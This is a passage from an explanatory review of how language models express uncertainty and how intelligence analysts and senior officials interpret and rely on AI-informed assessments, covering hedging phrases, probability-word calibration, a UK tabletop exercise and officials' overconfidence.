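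Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This alone does not show that first-person hedges work better, because the difference between the two could be due to chance. The result is still a reason for caution in intelligence work, where a summary written like an official report would use the impersonal form.

Small changes in wording may also affect whether readers rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives percentages for dozens of opening phrases, apparently the share of readers who relied on the answer that followed. The share was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure"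 may be noise.

The gap between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large for that. The gap also matters because "I'm not sure" was by far the most common hedge from the chat models in the study. If nearly all readers discard an answer that begins that way, a model that overuses the phrase will lead them to rely too little on its correct answers.

### What models mean by "likely"

People disagree about what probability words mean, and a model might use them in another way. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 probability expressions. They repeated every question ten times and compared the averages with a synthesis of 20 studies of people.

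The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave similar numbers for most of them. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people for both "likely" and "unlikely". The difference seemed about two points greater on average for the negative words, but the evidence was borderline.

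If a model writes that a move is "unlikely", a reader may assume a slightly lower chance than the probability the model assigns to that word. For current large models, this bias probably matters less than the disagreement among human readers that Wintle and colleagues found.

Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number and asked for a word to describe it, then gave it that word in a separate query and asked for a number. On average, the second number was within 4.5 points of the original for GPT-5.5 and within 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, was off by 27 points, which is worse than the average error of 25 from always answering 50. Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers steadier, but small models sometimes gave confused answers. In one trial that asked for an explanation, GPT-5.4-nano rated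 "impossible" as a 90% chance.

These queries presented the words on their own. In a sentence, the subject matter can affect the probability a model assigns to them. Belem and colleagues compared people with ten models in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024). Larger and newer models such as GPT-4 gave probabilities close to those people typically gave. But by Petridis and colleagues' account of the results, models assigned a higher probability to the same expression when it accompanied a statement they treated as true than when it accompanied one they treated as false. The effect was much larger than in people.

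This could distort a summary of surprising intelligence. If a trusted source says that a long-standing ally is "likely" to close its border, and most of the model's training text implies otherwise, the model might replace "likely" with a weaker word when it summarizes the report. None of these studies tested this, but an analyst could guard against it by having the tool quote the source's probability words.

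The number a model attaches to "likely" doesn't show how often its "likely" answers are right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, examined this with 115 phrases that people had rated in earlier research. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 use phrases from this list in answers to mathematics, science and medical questions, then converted each phrase to its average human rating. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the ratings predicted correct answers better than chance. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, where they did worse than chance. For GPT-4o on one set of science questions, the ratings beat both a token-probability method and semantic entropy by about five points of AUROC.

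Duan and colleagues attribute the poor results to differences in meaning. Like Petridis and colleagues, they found that models use "possible" with more confidence than people do. Their remedy is to learn a separate value for each phrase from the model's own record. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the average value of the phrases in that answer, the method chooses the values that minimise the total of:

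−z ln c − (1 − z) ln(1 − c)

When each answer contains one hedging phrase, the best value for a phrase is the share of answers containing it that were correct. If a model wrote "very likely" in 200 answers and 140 were correct, the value is 0.70. Some phrases are too rare to give a reliable share, so the researchers also pull the values of similar phrases towards each other. With these fitted values, hedging words did better than other methods that need only one answer, and about as well as methods that need several.

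### Reading a model's draft against an official scale

None of these studies tested a model that had been asked to use the UK's Probability Yardstick or the American scale in Directive 203. A draft that contains "likely" may therefore seem to follow one of these scales when it uses the word only in its ordinary sense. "Possible" is a bigger problem because neither scale includes it. An analyst might change it to "realistic possibility", but people typically read "possible" as 37%, which is below that term's range, and the models put it at 51%, which is above it.

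Developers can tell a model to use only the official terms, but the conversion will still be rough. An average error of five to seven points can move a judgement from the upper end of "likely" into the gap before "highly likely".

A more basic difficulty is that the official terms describe the chance of an event, whereas a model's hedge may describe the chance that it has read the source correctly. Suppose the sender of the intercepted message really did write "probably", and the analyst takes this to mean a 70% chance of a move on Tuesday. Suppose also that there is a 70% chance that the translation is right, and only a 10% chance of a move on Tuesday if it is wrong. The same calculation as for the launcher then gives the probability of the move:

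0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 52%

An analyst who copied "probably" into the assessment would be claiming a probability of 55% to 75% on the British scale. It is better to keep the sender's uncertainty separate from the uncertainty in the translation until the calculation. For example, the tool could quote the sender's words and report the uncertainty in its translation in a separate note.

A unit could then apply the approach of Duan and colleagues to the notes by having linguists check a few hundred translations and count how many were right at each level of stated doubt. The unit could not do the same for the model's forecasts until it knew the outcomes.

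*Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an article by a former American analyst in The Cipher Brief, proposes replacing the seven American probability terms with four broader ones. It also suggests asking a language model with access to the same reporting how likely an event is, so that analysts can compare its answer with their own. In the author's trial, ChatGPT rated a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine "Possible (30–50%)". The article reports only this one query and doesn't test whether such estimates are accurate. The order of the steps is sensible, though, because analysts who have already written down their own estimate can at least see whether the model's answer changed it.

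### Work with intelligence analysts

The reader experiments all used members of the public. Dreslin and Baweja, at the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, planned to ask analysts directly. Their 2025 report, *Yes, No, Maybe So*, describes the study's design, but they had not yet carried it out, so the report contains no findings about analysts.

In the plan, analysts from one high-stakes setting would take part in semi-structured interviews, which combine prepared questions with follow-ups. They would first describe how they deal with uncertainty in their current work, then look at several model outputs that express uncertainty and explain how they interpret them. The interviews should reveal misunderstandings that a questionnaire would miss, such as mistaking a model's uncertainty about a translation for the source's uncertainty about an event. They would not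 measure whether analysts accept right outputs and reject wrong ones.

The literature review in Dreslin and Baweja's report offers some hints. It describes a 2020 study by Schaekermann and colleagues of an AI assistant that flagged cases on which experts were likely to disagree and gave arguments for each side. Experts who used it reviewed a larger share of the contentious cases. The review also cites a 2017 finding that people interpret "I am certain" differently depending on the speaker's expertise. A language model's expertise is hard to judge and varies by subject, so analysts may disagree about how much weight to give the phrase when a model uses it.

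The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, a research partnership of American government, universities and industry, worked with design students at North Carolina State University on ways to mark doubtful passages in language models' summaries. One of the designers describes the work in *Developing visual conventions for explainable LLM outputs in intelligence analysis summaries*. The team first separated uncertainty in the intelligence traffic from uncertainty in the model's summary of it. The students produced about 150 visual studies, and feedback from the laboratory's staff helped reduce these to eight conventions. Analysts preferred simple marks, such as striking through text to reject it or making it more transparent to weaken a claim.

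The students also designed three speculative interfaces for "Sloane", a language analyst they invented, who loses time checking AI summaries because she can't tell which parts to doubt. One keeps a visual history of her queries and prompts her to return to earlier ones. Another gives her two AI agents, one to analyse and one to evaluate. The third adjusts its settings according to whether the work is exploratory, critical to a mission or part of a crisis.

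These are prototypes, and the account reports what analysts liked but includes no test of whether the marks improved their decisions. The two favourites, faded text and strikethrough, both carry some risk. Matzen and colleagues found that people reacted less to risks on a map when the colour faded, and faded text might likewise make analysts skip a claim that needed checking. Strikethrough is stronger than fading because it presents the claim as rejected.

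Suppose a summary makes 100 claims, of which 80 are true, and the tool's confidence scores have an AUROC of 0.75. If the scores of the true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that strikes out half of the 20 false claims would also strike out about 14 true ones, so most of the claims struck out would be true.

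## How senior decision-makers respond to AI-enriched intelligence

The finished assessment goes to an official or minister who has probably never seen the image, the classifier or the analyst's notes. Very few researchers have watched such people deal with AI-enriched intelligence, but Hughes and colleagues did for their Turing report for the Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO) and GCHQ.

Between June 2023 and January 2024, researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other government officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from various departments and agencies discussed a simulated election security crisis. The officials received assessments that supposedly drew on a machine-learning classifier. The researchers had invented the classifier and its outputs but made them technically plausible.

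The exercise tested a long-standing assumption among assessment bodies that busy decision-makers will trust the checks behind an assessment and take its confidence rating at face value. One interviewee thought a report had "gone wrong" if reading it took any skill or interpretation.

### How the officials reacted

The officials scrutinised the AI outputs much more than decision-makers usually scrutinise other intelligence, and they wanted more assurance before acting. A minority asked for technical details, such as how the developers had trained and evaluated the model and where it had been used before. All the officials were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret. They wanted corroboration that a person could follow, from open sources or secret reporting.

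Senior decision-makers generally trusted AI more to identify events than to determine causes. They considered its outputs a good reason to start an investigation or collect more information, but not enough on their own to justify high-stakes action.

This distinction is reasonable, because testers can check a classifier's labels against known cases, while the cause of a political event is often disputed for years. But the Air Force target recogniser that General Simpson described only had to identify missiles, and it was right about 25% of the time. The type of claim a tool makes is therefore a weaker guide to its reliability than whether anyone has tested it in similar conditions.

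Asking for corroboration was also sensible, provided the second source is independent. Suppose a classifier labels a group of social media accounts as foreign-run, and its test record supports a 70% chance that the label is right. An informant then reports the same thing, and such a report is four times as likely if the label is right as if it is wrong. The odds rise from 7:3 to 28:3, a probability of about 90%. If the informant was only repeating a list made with the same classifier, the probability should stay at 70%. Corroboration also takes time, and Hughes and colleagues warn that checking AI outputs by hand could use up the time the tools save.

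Officials with technical expertise led the discussion, which left the others out of parts of it. One participant admitted knowing too little about AI to feel confident making a decision. Another could not make a policy decision "without prior expert discussion and assurance about the model". The group's conclusion may therefore have depended on which experts attended. Delaying a decision also carries risk, since a real interference campaign would continue while officials waited for advice.

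In the interviews and focus groups, by contrast, participants generally agreed that most finished assessments would need to say only that analysts had used AI, because the analysts would already have allowed for its limitations. This is compatible with the result of the exercise if the participants had routine work in mind, since the exercise put AI outputs at the centre of a serious decision. Hughes and colleagues conclude that disclosure should depend on how much the AI influenced the judgement.

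Disclosure could also make decision-makers trust a tool too much or too little. One interviewee feared that details about a tool would lead them to give it too much weight and discard other sources. The officials in the exercise seem instead to have become warier. Hughes and colleagues also describe how an early AI warning of an attack might keep influencing officials after human analysts had lowered their estimate of the risk, and how a well-publicised failure by one AI system might lead officials to dismiss another. Both examples illustrate known biases that the exercise did not test.

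### Whether the officials were too cautious

The exercise can't show whether this caution was justified. It used a single fictional scenario, so nobody could check whether officials trusted the classifier more when it was right than when it was wrong. If the classifier's labels were right 90% of the time and a human source was right 70% of the time, doubting the classifier more than the source would be a mistake.

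The study also had no control group. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers would have had to give similar officials the same assessment with the same stated reliability, but attribute it to human analysts. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the officials asked more questions because of the AI or because the stakes were high, the source was new to them or the researchers had invited them to discuss AI. The senior officials also had a reason to avoid appearing credulous in front of 15 peers. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were observing them.

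The group format also makes the participants' agreement less informative. If two or three technical experts expressed discomfort first, the rest may have followed them, so the 16 reactions are not independent. The study gives few counts, so a reader can't tell how many officials distinguished between events and causes.

The exercise has these faults, but its participants were real senior officials, which is true of almost no other study of AI advice. It is good evidence of what such officials will ask for when they first encounter AI-enriched intelligence in a crisis, but weak evidence of how they would treat a familiar tool on an ordinary day.

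### Annexes, briefings and accreditation

Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting technical information in layers. The assessment should be clear to any reader, and those with more expertise could ask for a technical annex on the system's performance and limitations. They also want PHIA to issue guidance with standard terms for AI-related caveats and a threshold for when to tell readers that AI was used.

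The layers would spare most readers unnecessary detail, but the people who most need a warning may be the least likely to request an annex. Only a minority of the officials asked for technical information, and fewer than half of the participants in Wintle and colleagues' experiment opened a linked table of definitions. Any test result that could change the decision should therefore be in the assessment itself. For example, analysts could write that the classifier was right on 320 of 400 similar accounts but that nobody had tested it on accounts in this language.

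The study also recommends basic briefings on AI for decision-makers and their staff, and short, optional expert briefings immediately before high-stakes meetings. JIO and the National Security Secretariat would organise the expert briefings, drawing on the government's network of Chief Scientific Advisers. Officials could then consider the confidence ratings in advance, which might prevent technical colleagues from dominating the discussion, but only if the less technical officials attended the briefings.

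Decision-makers can struggle to understand technical information even when experts advise them. Hughes and colleagues point to the Covid-19 Inquiry, which heard that, as prime minister, Boris Johnson struggled with key terms, statistics and graphs, although a scientific advisory group was supporting the government.

They propose a formal accreditation programme for the AI systems themselves, with minimum requirements for robustness, security, transparency and a record of known biases. Each intelligence or assessment body would then use an accredited assurance process to decide whether a system suits a particular problem. They found no formally agreed minimum technical standards or accreditation process for AI systems in the UK government at the time.

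Separating these two decisions is a good idea, because no general certificate could cover every sensor, language and region. However, officials might take accreditation to mean that today's output is right. Accreditation would also have to expire, since a model can get worse over time.

### Would building trust improve decisions?

The stated purpose of training decision-makers is to "build their trust" in AI-informed assessments. But calibrated reliance requires officials to trust right outputs more than wrong ones. The table compares two possible effects of a briefing, using invented figures. In the first three columns of numbers, officials receive 100 AI-informed judgements, of which 80 are right. In the last column, officials have the same habits, but the model is right on only 40.

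| | Right judgements accepted | Wrong judgements accepted | Correct decisions | Correct decisions if only 40 are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the briefing | 48 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 62 | 66 |
| Briefing raises trust in everything | 64 of 80 | 11 of 20 | 73 | 59 |
| Briefing helps officials spot errors | 56 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 74 | 82 |

With the better model, both briefings produce about the same number of correct decisions, so counting only correct decisions would show little difference between them. But officials who simply trusted the model more would accept 11 wrong judgements instead of two, and they would do worse than before if an opponent learned to fool it.

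A general talk on AI fundamentals could easily have the first effect. A briefing on when this model fails is more likely to have the second, although it could also make officials reject too much of its advice. When Li and colleagues told people that a system was overconfident, those people rejected its advice more often than its overconfidence justified. No one has tested either kind of briefing on senior officials.

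Hughes and colleagues expect officials to want less assurance as they grow comfortable with AI, and suggest that the briefings may eventually become unnecessary. But familiarity would not make the model more accurate. It would be safer to end the briefings only after a test shows that officials can reject wrong outputs without them.

### What the UK has published since

The government released the study on 23 April 2024 with a press notice, *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, in which Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden promised to "carefully consider" the findings. The notice described the proposed training as a way for ministers and officials to build trust in the technology. Hughes and colleagues had written of trust in assessments informed by AI, a narrower aim because analysts will have checked the outputs behind them.

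Some general training followed. In *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2024), the Central Digital and Data Office announced more than 70 new online AI courses for civil servants. The Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) learning and development* page lists courses for all government analysts and notes that "AI in Action" is the theme of the civil service's 2026 training campaign. Neither set of courses is specific to intelligence.

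The standards for intelligence analysts have changed less. The January 2025 *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* covers handling quantitative data and judging probabilities. Expert analysts are expected to look for ways that emerging technologies could improve their methods and to reduce the risks, but the framework lists no AI skills. Analysts at the second of its four levels must already describe the strengths and weaknesses of their sources and reflect them in their probability terms and confidence ratings. They could assess an AI model as a source in the same way. But the data skills required at that level are limited to reading charts and correcting basic errors, so an analyst could meet the standard without knowing what calibration means.

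PHIA's March 2025 guidance on uncertainty does not mention AI, so it lacks both the standard terms for AI limitations and the disclosure threshold that Hughes and colleagues had requested eleven months earlier. In June 2026, PHIA's web page for the guidance listed no revision.

PHIA may have issued internal advice on AI. Hughes and colleagues could not discuss in an unclassified report how far assessment bodies had adopted AI, and any guidance could be secret too. The Joint Intelligence Organisation lists the impact of emerging technologies among its projects, and its Intelligence Assessment Academy trains analysts in a profession of more than 1,700 people. None of these public documents describes an accreditation programme or pre-meeting briefings for ministers.

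### What analysts would need to learn

An essay from June 2026, *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, proposes AI training as a basic requirement for every all-source analyst. It is a preprint without peer review and reports no experiment. Its main argument is that analysts need to understand and question AI outputs but do not need to build or operate the tools. They should be able to answer three sets of questions:

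- Which questions can the tool address, and are they relevant to what the decision-maker needs to know?
- What data did its developers train it on, and how similar is that data to the present case?
- What does the output represent (a description, an estimate, a classification or a causal relationship), and what limits its reliability?

An analyst might discover that developers trained the election classifier to find automated accounts, while the minister wants to know whether the accounts are under foreign control. A high score would then correctly indicate automation without establishing foreign control.

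The essay separates AI-facilitated outputs, which speed up work that people could do themselves, from AI-generated outputs, which come from patterns that people might never find. A translation is usually AI-facilitated, while a previously unknown link among millions of financial records is AI-generated. Analysts can check a sample of translations by hand, so they should need only modest extra training for such tools, according to the essay. A hidden pattern is much harder to check because there may be no human answer to compare it with. In a companion preprint, *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), Ellison argues that most analysts get little training in what either kind of output represents.

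The essay is probably too relaxed about the first kind. People can label vehicles in satellite images, yet the models that Lehmann and colleagues tested made many confident mistakes under simulated cloud. Small samples can also miss many errors. If an analyst checks 50 of 5,000 translations at random and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be almost 6%, or nearly 300 translations.

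The essay is more persuasive about outputs that match what the analyst already believed. These attract less scrutiny, although they may result from chance, a flaw in the method or deliberate deception. The essay also argues that analysts can't leave evaluation to specialists, because those who build or operate a tool may have financial or professional reasons to overstate its value. Officials who want an expert in the room face the same risk. A scientific adviser with no stake in the tool would be a better choice than its developer.

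The three sets of questions are short enough for a minister's briefing too. They focus on whether the model fits the case, so they seem more likely to help officials spot errors than a general introduction to AI would.

### How well officials judge uncertainty themselves

The officials in the Turing exercise were warier of AI than of their usual sources, but their own judgement is also fallible. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) measured how well national security officials estimate probabilities without AI. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 officials took his surveys at the US National War College, the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and 73% were serving military personnel. In most groups, over 90% of those eligible took part.

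Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as "NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined." Most statements were about current facts, and some were forecasts. The officials made 63,130 judgements, and those who answered in percentages were heavily overconfident.

| Probability the officials gave | Share of those statements that were true |
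|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% |

Members of the public in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, did much better, though they were answering different questions. Events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time.

The officials knew something about the subjects, because the statements they rated more likely were true more often. But on average, they were so overconfident that they would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. That would have given them a Brier score of 0.250, where lower is better. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% did worse than 0.250. Almost all (96%) would have improved their scores by being less certain about every answer.

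The problem remained when officials expressed their certainty in words. Statements they rated "almost certain," using a list of standard American terms, were false 32% of the time.

The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were given. Friedman asked some officials to estimate the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others to estimate the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110% on average, and the total was above 100% for 244 questions.

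These were quick answers to a survey, without research, discussion or consequences, and Friedman presents them as a measure of intuition. The size of the gap also depends on the questions, since a survey with many surprising answers would make anyone look overconfident. Studies of analysts' real work have had mixed results. In three that Friedman cites, 1,514 Canadian forecasts were underconfident, 199 American judgements on nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first and later improved, and 99 American forecasts erred in both directions. His own results are therefore a better guide to a minister's first reaction to an assessment than to the probabilities analysts write in it.

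### What two minutes of training changed

Before some of the surveys, Friedman randomly chose 689 officials to read a short explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been. It included a calibration plot and the advice that almost everyone would have done better with less certainty. The officials spent an average of two minutes on it. Another 643 went straight to the questions.

The average Brier score was 0.274 with the training and 0.291 without it, a difference far too large to be due to chance. About 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. The training therefore did little to help officials tell true statements from false ones, and their average score was still worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

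Officials took the survey immediately after reading the explanation, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Longer training may have a larger effect. Friedman cites a study by Kelly and Mandel in which a six-video course significantly improved intelligence analysts' accuracy. The Dartmouth news article *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* reports that the participating colleges have since made Friedman's training part of their core curricula.

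### How overconfidence could distort a good score

Friedman did not test how officials read probabilities from a model, so any claim about how they would use a classifier's score is an inference. The most likely problem is that they would give their own hunches too much weight relative to the score.

Suppose a well-calibrated classifier gives a 90% chance that a group of accounts is foreign-run, and a minister already has an opinion that feels 90% certain. For simplicity, assume that foreign and domestic groups are equally common and that the minister's errors are unrelated to the classifier's. If the minister's hunches of this strength are right 90% of the time, they deserve odds of 9:1, the same as the score. If they are right only 57% of the time, as in the surveys, they deserve odds of about 1.3:1. Multiplying the odds when the two agree, and dividing them when they disagree, gives the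 chance that the classifier is right:

| | If the hunch is as good as it feels | If the hunch is right 57% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Minister agrees with the classifier | 99% | 92% |
| Minister disagrees with the classifier | 50% | 87% |

A minister who gave a hunch as much weight as an AI classifier's score would be too sure of the classifier when the two agreed. When they disagreed, the minister would consider them equally likely to be right, even though the classifier was much more likely to be right. Even a perfectly calibrated score could therefore lead to overconfidence in one meeting and underreliance in the next.

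Officials could also introduce overconfidence when they judge what the model leaves out. In the exercise, they trusted AI less on causes, so they would have to judge those some other way. If the accounts are 90% likely to be foreign-run, and a minister feels 90% sure that foreign-run accounts would be trying to change the election result, the probability that both are true seems to be 81%. But if beliefs held with that certainty are right only 57% of the time, the probability is about 51%.

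Decision-makers' tendency to believe the statement in front of them could make a single label for a set of accounts, such as "foreign-run", more convincing than it should be. Friedman recommends considering several hypotheses at once. An assessment could do this by giving the chances that the accounts belong to a foreign state, a domestic group or unconnected individuals, with the three figures adding up to 100%.

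Training officials against overconfidence could lead them to discount reliable AI confidence scores. Friedman advises officials to treat outcomes they consider likely as closer to 60% than to 90%, and to correct other people's advice in the same way. This makes sense for a colleague's untested opinion. But if tests in similar conditions show that a classifier's 0.90 labels are right 90% of the time, an official who marked them down to 60% would discard good evidence. Officials would need to learn to correct each source by its own record and apply the general discount only to sources without one.
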